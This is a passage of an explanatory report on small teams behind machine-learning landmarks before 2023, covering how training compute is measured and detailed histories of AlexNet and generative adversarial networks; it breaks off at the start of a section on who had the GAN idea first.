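# Small teams behind landmark machine-learning advances before 2023

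## How to measure the size of a team and of a training run

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The field changed direction several times between 2012 and 2022, and popular history credits at least five of those changes to small teams, meaning roughly one to ten people who did the decisive work, whatever the size of their organisation. The five are AlexNet (2012), which classifies photographs; generative adversarial networks (2014), which produce artificial images; the Transformer (2017), the design behind most current language models, and GPT-1 (2018), an early model that used it; the open language models of the volunteer group EleutherAI (2020–2022); and Stable Diffusion (2022), an image generator that anyone could download. Each was a landmark in that much of the field later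 worked on it or used it.

People cite these advances when they argue about who can still make progress in AI and whether an obscure group could build a dangerous system. Both arguments depend on how small the teams and training runs were, and measuring that takes a few defined terms and a little arithmetic.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes a number on. These connection strengths are the network's weights. The term "parameters" also covers a few other learned numbers, but in practice the two terms are nearly interchangeable. A network learns which features to detect without anyone programming them in. The *International AI Safety Report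 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

Training sets the network's weights. The developer usually starts with random weights and a dataset of examples, such as labelled photographs or pages of text. The network processes some examples (the forward pass), and a formula measures how far its output was from the desired one. A second calculation then runs back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass). The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats the cycle with new examples. An epoch is one trip through the whole dataset. For text, the unit of data is the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, and the language models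 in these cases mostly learned by predicting the next token.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model, and an open-weight model is one whose file anyone may download. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, at a small fraction of the original cost. Replication is much harder because it means rebuilding a known result from public information, without the original code or weights, which requires paying for the training again. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time and usually one of the most expensive to train.

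Training consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and much of this arithmetic can happen at the same time. GPUs (graphics processing units) suit this work because manufacturers designed them to draw computer graphics, which needs the same kind of parallel arithmetic. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) credit the first use of GPUs for training with bringing about deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) around 2010 to 2012.

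### Counting operations

In machine learning, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run a model. It can refer to either a total or a rate, which are related like distance and speed. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP (floating-point operations) it uses, where each FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Hardware capacity is the rate at which a set of chips can perform these operations, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

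People sometimes confuse the rate at which operations are performed with the total number performed, because "flops" is used for both. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs*, one commenter quoted somebody who had written that the human brain uses about 10¹⁶ "flops" and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed about 10²³ "flops" for training, ten million times more than the brain. The first number is a rate per second and the second is a total, so dividing the second by the first gives ten million seconds. On those figures, training GPT-3 took about as many operations as a brain performs in four months.

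A common unit for the total compute used in a training run is the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in 24 hours at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum usually counts as two operations, but computer-vision papers count the pair as one, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). Two sources can therefore give figures for the same run that differ by a factor of two.

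Researchers estimate training compute in two standard ways. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved

Peak speed is the FLOP/s figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Real training never reaches it, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips finish, and the work does not divide evenly among them. The research group Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, its account of how it fills gaps in its database of models, puts the typical fraction of peak speed at 30–50% for large runs across many chips. Its own experiments with image networks on single chips, described in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gave a wider range of 30–75%.

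A chip has several peak speeds because it runs faster when it stores each number with fewer digits. Epoch AI averaged the peak speeds of the GPUs that researchers reported using in each year and found about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2012 and 6.5 × 10¹³ in 2021, both at the standard 32-bit precision. At 16 bits, the 2021 average was 3.7 × 10¹⁴. So "two GPUs for a week" means little without a date, and a wrong guess about number format can throw an estimate off by a factor of five or six.

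Here is an invented example. A team runs eight chips for ten days (864,000 seconds). Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the team achieves 35% of it:

8 × 864,000 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is 2.8 petaflop/s-days. The team's hardware capacity, a separate figure, is 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at peak.

The second method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic. For language models it comes down to a short rule:

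training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin, which Kaplan and colleagues set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each layer needs two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size: one to find how its weights should change, and one to hand the error back to the layer before. Two plus four is six. Suppose that the invented team trained a language model with 200 million parameters on 200 billion tokens:

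6 × (2 × 10⁸) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The two answers match because the numbers were invented to match. For a real run, comparing the two answers can reveal errors. If the second method gives more operations than the chips could have performed at full speed, something in the account of the run is wrong.

The short rule leaves out the arithmetic a Transformer does to relate the tokens of a passage to one another. Kaplan and colleagues treat this arithmetic as minor when the model represents each token with a list of numbers longer than about a twelfth of the passage's length in tokens. The rule also fails for many image networks, because they apply the same few weights at every position in a picture and so do more arithmetic than the number of weights suggests. For these networks, Epoch AI counts two operations per connection in the forward pass, multiplies by three to include the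 backward pass, and then multiplies by the number of examples and the number of epochs. This matters particularly for AlexNet and Stable Diffusion. Where the published details allow it, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method, which usually requires a guess about the fraction of peak performance achieved.

These measures are all imprecise. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their margin of error at 90% confidence, which is a factor of 3 for the best estimates, 10 for the middle grade, and about 31 for the speculative ones. Companies with their own records can be much more accurate. The European Commission expects them to come within 30%, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should calculate training compute for the EU's AI Act. For a model from 2012 or 2014, a factor-of-two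 disagreement between sources is too small to matter.

A larger problem is that the total normally covers only the training of the final model. The European Commission tells developers that they need not count exploratory research whose only contribution was what people learned from it, or failed experiments with artificial training data whose results they discarded. This is reasonable for deciding which models a law covers, but the total understates what a team needed, possibly by a lot, because a small final run can follow a long series of unreported runs.

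Whether a compute total counts as large also depends on its date. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, a rate that multiplies it by about 2.7 million in ten years. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The invented run above would be roughly one four-hundred-thousandth of that, but it would have been enormous in 2012. Each of the five cases is therefore most fairly compared with other work from the same year.

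### Four senses of "small"

A small team, a small computer, a small budget and an outsider's position are four separate facts, and a project can easily have one without the others. Popular accounts of these episodes tend to treat them as one. Sastry and colleagues separate the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people needed for all three. A shortage of one of these inputs does not imply a shortage of the others.

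- Few authors. What counts is the number of people who did the decisive work, which is not always the number of names on the paper. Author lists can include supervisors who advised from a distance, and they leave out the strangers who wrote the software or labelled the data.
- Little hardware. This means both the capacity of the chips and the total compute, judged against contemporaries.
- Little money. A team can use a great deal of hardware and pay nothing for it, if somebody lends the machines. Most AI developers do not own their compute: Sastry and colleagues report that they mostly rent it from cloud companies, and that most major developers of large models either belong to one of the three dominant cloud companies or have a partnership with one. The useful figures are what the team paid and what the same machine time would have cost at market prices.
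- No large institution behind the work. An institution supplies salaries, colleagues, data and a reputation, as well as machines. The machines alone make a difference. When Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings, they found that industry-affiliated groups reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did.

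In one imaginary case, a doctoral student trains a model on a thousand GPUs that a company has lent for a month. There is one author and no bill, but the hardware and the institution that provided it are both large. In another, two engineers at a technology giant try an idea on a single spare GPU. Their headcount, spending and hardware are small, but their institution is large. It pays them to have ideas and can run a good one on thousands of chips the following week. A newspaper could call either of these a tiny team, but a policy that might have stopped the student would not have affected the engineers.

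Each of the five cases therefore gets a score on all four measures, and a comparison of the scores follows the last case.

### The choice of cases

This report covers these five advances because other researchers or the public adopted them widely, they are usually credited to a handful of people, and enough records survive to check who did the work and on what machines.

The main weakness of these five cases is that all of them succeeded. Thousands of small groups worked on machine learning in those years, most of them did not change the field, and no list of them exists. Five landmark advances would be a very high success rate if a hundred small teams had attempted something comparably ambitious, but would look more like luck if a hundred thousand had. The five histories would read the same either way. They show what a few people did with certain resources and, in some detail, what those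 people relied on. They don't show how likely a small team was to succeed. They also don't show that small teams do better than large ones, because the large teams' successes and failures are missing too.

Larger datasets have the same problem. The caption to OpenAI's well-known chart of growth in training compute, reproduced by AI Impacts in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, describes the entries as relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough information for an estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues started with a list of more than 650 "notable" models, chosen for citations, historical importance, record results, or wide use. They then dropped the wide-use criterion because companies with millions of customers can meet it much more easily. They name Stable Diffusion as one of the models that qualified only through wide use,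 and describe it as a product of industry, although university researchers devised the method.

This report judges landmark advances by their adoption, which favors methods that large companies put into their products over equally good ones from universities. Choosing cases for their reputation as small-team work creates a bias in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

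The period ends in 2022 partly because the records get worse after that. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training compute, and Epoch AI describes its own estimate for the model as speculative, since it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Without this information, nobody can properly score a case on hardware or money. Large models were also coming mostly from industry by then. Besiroglu and colleagues count 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, including 16 from industry alone and one from academia alone. By 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

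Judging how widely an advance has been adopted also takes some years, and enough time has passed to judge the advances of 2022. The report covers only advances made before 2023, so its lack of later cases is not evidence that small teams have stopped making comparable ones.

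## AlexNet: three researchers and two gaming cards, 2012

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises what a photograph shows. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and it won a public contest in 2012 by a wide margin. The historian Hansen Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum, that almost none of the leading computer-vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. Krizhevsky trained the network in a bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games.

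### Who did what

The contest, held every year since 2010, used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had built with her students. Entrants received about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and their programs had to label 150,000 others. The main score was the top-5 error rate, the share of test photographs for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

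Entering the ImageNet competition was Sutskever's idea. He believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he learned about the ImageNet dataset. Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, fast GPU code for image networks, and tried it on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images. Sutskever saw that the same code could handle ImageNet, which he later called "a highly non-obvious realization at the time" in Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough to dominate*. According to Quartz, Hinton resisted at first because the network would still need people to label each picture, and he wanted networks that learned the labels for themselves.

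Hinton described the division of labour to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. He said Sutskever pushed for the project, prepared the images and helped to design the network. Krizhevsky wrote the code, which Hinton believed was much better than anyone else's for running this kind of network on several GPUs. Hinton bought the two cards and contributed a few ideas, including the type of unit and a method called dropout (both explained below).

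Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. Quartz reports that he needed six months to match the existing ImageNet results and another six to reach the ones the team submitted.

### How the network works

The network receives a photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers (for red, green and blue) at each pixel. It passes these 150,528 numbers through eight layers of learned weights and produces 1,000 probabilities, one for each category.

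The first five layers are convolutional. In an ordinary, "fully connected" layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer instead has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The program lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high if that patch of the image resembles the filter's pattern. The program then moves the filter a few pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image, producing a map of where the pattern occurs. Because the filter's weights are the same at every position, a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere.

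AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each is 11 pixels square and covers all three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the whole layer has about 35,000. The rule of six operations per parameter does not work here because the program applies each filter at 55 × 55 positions, which takes about 105 million multiplications for each photograph.

Each of the other convolutional layers applies its filters to the maps from the layer before. After the first, second and fifth layers, the program shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last three layers are fully connected, and the first of them holds most of the network's 60 million parameters. The convolutional layers hold few parameters, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that removing any of the middle layers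 made the network's top guess wrong about two percentage points more often.

Training a network this large raised two problems, speed and overfitting. For speed, the most important choice was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit in a network applies a function to the weighted sum of its inputs, x, and passes on the result. The usual function had been an S-shaped curve such as tanh(x), which is nearly flat for large positive or negative inputs. On the flat parts, changing a weight barely affects the error, so learning is slow. A ReLU computes max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it never flattens out for large positive inputs. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh units. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented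 with such large networks using the older units.

Overfitting happens when a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, which is not much for setting 60 million parameters. The team's first remedy was data augmentation, making altered copies of the training images. They stored each photograph at 256 × 256 pixels and trained on randomly chosen 224 × 224 patches and their mirror images. This multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048, although the copies were very similar to one another. They also varied the colour and brightness slightly. The computer's CPU made these copies while the GPUs were processing the previous batch, so augmentation added almost no time.

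The other remedy for overfitting was dropout. During training, the program switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, choosing afresh for every example. Because any of the other units might be off, each unit had to learn features that were useful in many combinations. For testing, the program used all the units and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but the network overfitted substantially without it.

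The network was also too big for one card. Each GTX 580 had 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The third layer, for example, took input from both cards, while each half of the fourth layer took input only from its own card. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. The split also led the first-layer filters to specialise. In every run, those on one card came to detect mostly colours, while those on the other mostly ignored them.

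### The contest

The team entered as SuperVision. Its best entry had a top-5 error rate of 15.315%, against 26.172% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo group called ISI, according to ImageNet's results page (2012). The table gives each team's best classification entry, plus SuperVision's entry without extra data.

| Entry | Team members | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SuperVision (Toronto), with extra ImageNet data | 3 | 15.3% |
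| SuperVision (Toronto), contest data only | 3 | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | 7 | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 4 | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | 4 | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 3 | 29.6% |
| LEAR-XRCE | 4 | 34.5% |

The extra data made little difference to the margin. SuperVision also won the second task, locating the object as well as naming it, with an error rate of 33.5% against Oxford's 50.0%. A later analysis by ImageNet found that SuperVision beat ISI at classification in nearly all categories.

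Every team on the list was small. The winning team, SuperVision, had fewer members than most of its rivals, but groups of three to seven were normal for this kind of research in 2012. SuperVision stood out because its network learned everything from the raw pixels. The leading rivals used formulas that researchers had designed by hand to summarise shapes and colours, and trained only a relatively simple classifier on top.

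### The compute, worked out two ways

The paper gives enough detail to calculate the training compute from the arithmetic. Adding up the layers at their published sizes gives about 0.72 billion multiplications for one photograph, each with an addition to go with it, so a forward pass takes about 1.45 billion operations. Multiplying by three adds the backward pass. The team trained the network for about 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs:

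90 × 1.2 million × 3 × 1.45 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how much compute well-known results had used, arrives at the same total, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Training took five to six days, and OpenAI puts the peak speed of a GTX 580 at 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Over 5.5 days (475,200 seconds), two cards at full speed would have performed

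2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The cards therefore achieved about 31% of their peak, which is normal for real training, so the two accounts of the run are consistent. The operation count is the least certain number. Krizhevsky and colleagues' contest slides list 630 million connections for the network, which would lower the total to 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

These totals cover one network, but the winning entry combined seven. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, far ahead of ISI. The 16.4% entry averaged the predictions of five networks, and the 15.3% entry added two more that the team had first trained on the entire ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. The totals also leave out the year of experiments. If the two cards had run nonstop for a year, they could have completed about 66 training runs of this length, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nobody has published how many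 runs Krizhevsky did, but the whole project probably used many times the compute of the run that people usually cite.

Krizhevsky and colleagues described AlexNet as one of the largest convolutional networks anyone had trained. OpenAI estimates that most of the notable results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs and between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days, which puts AlexNet near the middle of the range. The runs near the top came later. VGG, an image network from 2014, took about 18 times as much compute as AlexNet, while the dropout experiments that Hinton's group published in 2012 took less than half as much. OpenAI's list is selective, so a larger run could be missing from it. Still, two consumer cards were enough in 2012 to train a network on about the same scale as the leading published work, because few researchers had yet learned to use many GPUs together. As training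 compute grew, two cards were no longer enough to match that work.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 better methods allowed a network to match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. Running at the same efficiency as before, Krizhevsky's two cards would need about three hours to train such a network.

### What the team did not make

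The data was probably the most expensive part of AlexNet. Li began work on ImageNet in the mid-2000s and took its categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words. She planned to have Princeton undergraduates check images from the web, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its workers finished the job in two years, with three people checking each of the 14 million images, and the cost nearly exhausted the laboratory's budget. The AlexNet paper lists none of these workers as authors, and the Toronto team used their work without paying for it.

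In a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" and gave much of the remaining credit to the researchers who had spent years developing convolutional networks.

That research was decades old. Hinton and two colleagues had popularised backpropagation, the standard method for calculating the backward pass, in 1986. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, then used it to train convolutional networks that read handwriting, and by the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with them. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks. But a network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters.

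The remaining requirement was CUDA, Nvidia's software that lets programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics. Nvidia spent heavily on CUDA, which it announced in 2006 and intended for scientific computing rather than neural networks. Demand was weak, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. Hinton's group was an early user. After the group trained a speech-recognition network with CUDA, Hinton told an audience of about a thousand researchers in 2009 to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

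AlexNet had three authors, and one of them, Alex Krizhevsky, did nearly all the programming. The hardware cost little because it was only two consumer graphics cards, but it supported one of the bigger training runs of 2012. Of the four measures of smallness, popular accounts mislead most about the institution. Krizhevsky's computer was in a bedroom, but he belonged to one of the few university groups in the world that had worked on neural networks for decades, and his supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, was among the most experienced people in the field.

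### How long the result would have waited

Other researchers were close. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had also trained a convolutional network on GPUs, and their system, DanNet, won four image-recognition contests in 2011. Krizhevsky and colleagues cited the group's work and noted that their own two-card design somewhat resembled it. Hsu attributes DanNet's weaker influence to the smaller datasets in those contests. LeCun realised that convolutional networks could win the ImageNet contest and tried to get his students and postdoctoral researchers to enter, but Hinton told Mitchell that they all declined.

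By 2011 at least two other laboratories had the main method, the dataset was public and the cards were on sale. The contest ran every year, and faster GPUs kept making the job easier. Without the Toronto team, somebody else would probably have produced a similar result within a year or two. That is a guess, but it is hard to see how it could have taken a decade.

There is some evidence for a longer delay. Two ImageNet contests had passed without a deep network among the entries. According to the reprint, the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks, so a narrower victory might have persuaded fewer people. The speed at which others copied AlexNet is a poor guide to how long the delay would have been, because they had already seen that the approach worked. By Hinton's account, Andrew Zisserman's group at Oxford, which had entered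 the 2012 contest with hand-designed methods, was building better networks than Toronto's after about a year. The Oxford group's success does show how briefly a small team could keep a lead once it had published.

On the photographs from the 2010 contest, the best published top-5 error fell from 28.2% to 25.7% by 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%, a drop that would have taken about three and a half years at the earlier pace. A more careful comparison of winning contest results, in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, puts the jump at three years of progress.

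That figure depends on how one measures progress. Cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also tried two scales that give more weight to improvements at low error rates. The jump equaled four years of progress using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. All three figures are below the ten years AI Impacts requires to call a jump a large discontinuity. But none of them deserves much confidence, because there were only two earlier years of contest data and the prior trend could have had almost any shape.

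AlexNet's most important effect was on what researchers chose to work on, which error rates don't measure. The computer-vision community switched to deep networks over the next year or two, according to the 2017 reprint, and by 2015 larger networks and better techniques had cut the error by a further factor of three.

### The sale to Google

Companies began making offers within weeks of the contest. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that the Chinese technology company Baidu offered $12 million. Hinton had no idea what the work was worth, and his department chair, an expert on auctions, suggested holding one. The three researchers set up a company, DNNresearch. Hinton told Mitchell that its sole purpose was to let a larger company hire them by buying it.

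The auction took place in December 2012, while Hinton was at Lake Tahoe for the conference where the team was presenting its paper. Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that Hinton ran it from Room 731 of Harrah's, a casino hotel, and that Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up, emailed their bids. Each bid had to exceed the last by at least $1 million. DeepMind dropped out early. When the price reached $44 million, Hinton and his students stopped the auction and chose Google, where Hinton had enjoyed working the previous summer.

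Space Daily's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Google announced the purchase in March 2013 without disclosing the price. Google was mostly paying for the researchers, since it already had a working copy of the network. It had asked an intern, Wojciech Zaremba, to rebuild the network from the published paper, and Quartz reports that he succeeded and that the company called his version WojNet, following its practice of naming networks after their creators. Google renamed it AlexNet once Krizhevsky joined the staff.

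Hinton kept a part-time post in Toronto and told the student newspaper, The Varsity, that he and his students could still publish whatever they liked (*Google acquires U of T start-up*, 2013). He said he was going to Google to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation" (AFP, *Google buys machine learning startup*, 2013).

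## Generative adversarial networks: an idea tested in one evening, 2014

AlexNet labels existing photographs, while a generative model learns from examples to produce new ones that resemble them. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, who had just handed in his doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, thought of training such a model by setting it against a second network, and he had it drawing handwritten digits the same night. His generative adversarial network, or GAN, stayed popular with researchers for at least five years. They had written hundreds of papers on GANs by February 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018).

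### The argument in the bar

*Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025) gives the fullest account of that night, in Goodfellow's own words. He was at a farewell party about two weeks before the paper deadline for the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Some of his fellow students wanted to train a network to make pictures by comparing the statistics of its output with those of real photographs. They would start with the average pixel brightness, then use the correlations between pairs of pixels, and then the product of the pixels in every group of three. They asked him how to write a program that could handle so many triplets.

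Clever programming could not have solved this problem, because a colour image of just 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which form about 4.8 billion different triplets. At four bytes each, the triplets from a single image would fill 19 gigabytes. Goodfellow recalled in *Ian Goodfellow*, an interview with the AI newsletter The Batch, that a GPU of the time had about 1.5 gigabytes of memory.

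Goodfellow suggested that a second network could learn which features to check, perhaps a thousand of them. He told The Batch that he had earlier considered using a network to score a speech-synthesis contest, but dropped the idea because entrants could have exploited that particular network's weaknesses. If the judging network kept learning as the pictures improved, its weaknesses would keep changing.

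Goodfellow's friends replied that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the process. He explained on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that they were thinking of deep Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative model whose training also ran two processes at once. Several people in the laboratory, including Goodfellow, had tried to train these machines to produce colour photographs but could not keep the two processes in step. He thought he would probably have rejected his own idea for the same reason if it had come to him at lunch, without a drink.

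In all the retellings, Goodfellow built the first version that night and it worked at the first attempt, but the details differ. According to MIT Technology Review, he coded "into the early hours", while Goodfellow told Bauman he stayed up for only an hour after getting home. He told Bauman the network produced digits in two minutes, but told The Batch it took "tens of minutes". The party was for one newly graduated student in the magazine's version, and for both Goodfellow and his colleague Razvan Pascanu in Bauman's. Nearly everything known about the evening comes from Goodfellow's memory, although he says the first digits are still in his sent email.

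The next day Goodfellow asked who wanted to write a paper with him. Seven people joined, and they finished it in about two weeks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), they thanked the bar, Les Trois Brasseurs, "for stimulating our creativity".

### A game between two networks

The first network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The second, the discriminator D, takes any image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training revolves around one quantity:

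V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs

V reaches its maximum, zero, when D outputs 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one. At each step, the training program adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and then the generator's weights to lower it. Mathematicians call this a minimax game, because one player minimises what the other maximises. The generator never receives a real image. Its weights change only through the backward pass, which runs through the discriminator and shows how each pixel must change for the image to look more real.

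The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(x) be the frequency of an image x among real images, and p_g(x) its frequency among generated ones. With the generator held fixed, that image contributes

p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_g(x) × log(1 − D(x))

to V. Write a and b for the two frequencies and y for D(x). The slope of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when a(1 − y) = by, or y = a/(a + b). The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so this is the maximum:

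best D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image makes up 3% of the real set and 1% of the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it a value of 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. A value above 0.5 means that the generator produces the image too rarely, and training pushes the generator to produce it more often. Once the image makes up 3% of both sets, the best value is 0.03/0.06 = 0.5. If the generator matches the real frequency of every image, the best value is 0.5 for all of them, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

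At that point V equals log ½ + log ½, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a generator facing the best discriminator cannot push V below this value, and reaches it only by matching the real distribution exactly. Their proof treats the frequencies as directly adjustable, but real training adjusts a network's weights, so the team conceded in the published version of the paper that the proofs do not apply in practice.

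### Why training was unstable

Training an ordinary network reduces a single error and usually makes steady progress, but in a GAN, a step that improves one network can undo the other's last improvement. For example, suppose one player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. They balance at x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, the first player reduces x and the second increases y. When x turns negative, the second player starts reducing y, and when y turns negative too, the first starts increasing x. The pair circles zero without settling there, and it spirals outwards if each step is a fixed multiple of the slope. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, reported that GANs often oscillated in a similar way, moving from one kind of image to another without reaching a balance.

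Another problem appears early in training, when the generated images are so poor that the discriminator assigns them almost no probability of being real. If D(G(z)) is 0.001, doubling it to 0.002 changes log(1 − D(G(z))) by only 0.001, so the generator gets almost no signal about which changes help. The 2014 paper proposed training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which the same doubling increases by 0.69.

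The most troublesome failure was mode collapse, in which the generator turns many random inputs into nearly the same image. A generator trained on digits might produce only 1s, because the current discriminator rates them most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject them, the generator switches to 7s, and the cycle continues without the generator ever learning to produce all ten digits. Goodfellow wrote that complete collapse was rare but partial collapse, such as many images showing the same dog from different angles, was common. One remedy let the discriminator compare each image with the rest of its batch, which made near-duplicates easy to detect.

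### Why one evening was enough

Goodfellow could test the idea quickly, and would have lost only an hour's sleep if it had failed, because he needed very little data to see whether it worked. He used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and anyone can tell at a glance whether a network's output looks like a digit. Even if training took half an hour on a card like Krizhevsky's, running at full speed, it would have used about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 0.6% of AlexNet's training run.

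Goodfellow also started with most of the program already written. For the discriminator he reused a network from his earlier paper on classifying images, and he flipped a copy of it upside down to make the generator. The main new code reversed the learning signal. He kept the earlier paper's settings and told Bauman that he was "incredibly lucky" they worked, since a new network often needs dozens of trial runs on a computer cluster. With other settings, the test could easily have failed that night even though the idea was sound.

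The hour of coding drew on several years of work on generative models in a laboratory led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field. The laboratory maintained its own neural network software, Theano, and one of its employees, Frédéric Bastien, rushed to finish a feature that the paper needed. Two public computing services, Compute Canada and Calcul Québec, supplied machines for the full set of experiments, and a Google fellowship supported Goodfellow. The project was small on three of the four measures of smallness, since one person did the decisive work on very little hardware and at almost no cost, but the institution was as strong as AlexNet's.

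The paper's results were modest. On one statistical test of MNIST digits, the GAN scored 225, against 214 for the best competing method tested. It came second on a set of small portraits, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their images were better than those of existing methods. They also trained the network on CIFAR-10, the small colour images that Krizhevsky had used before ImageNet, but nobody could recognise the objects it produced. Goodfellow told The Batch that these pictures were "an exciting, new kind of crap". Only people with long experience of failed generative models saw any promise in them.

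### Who had the idea first

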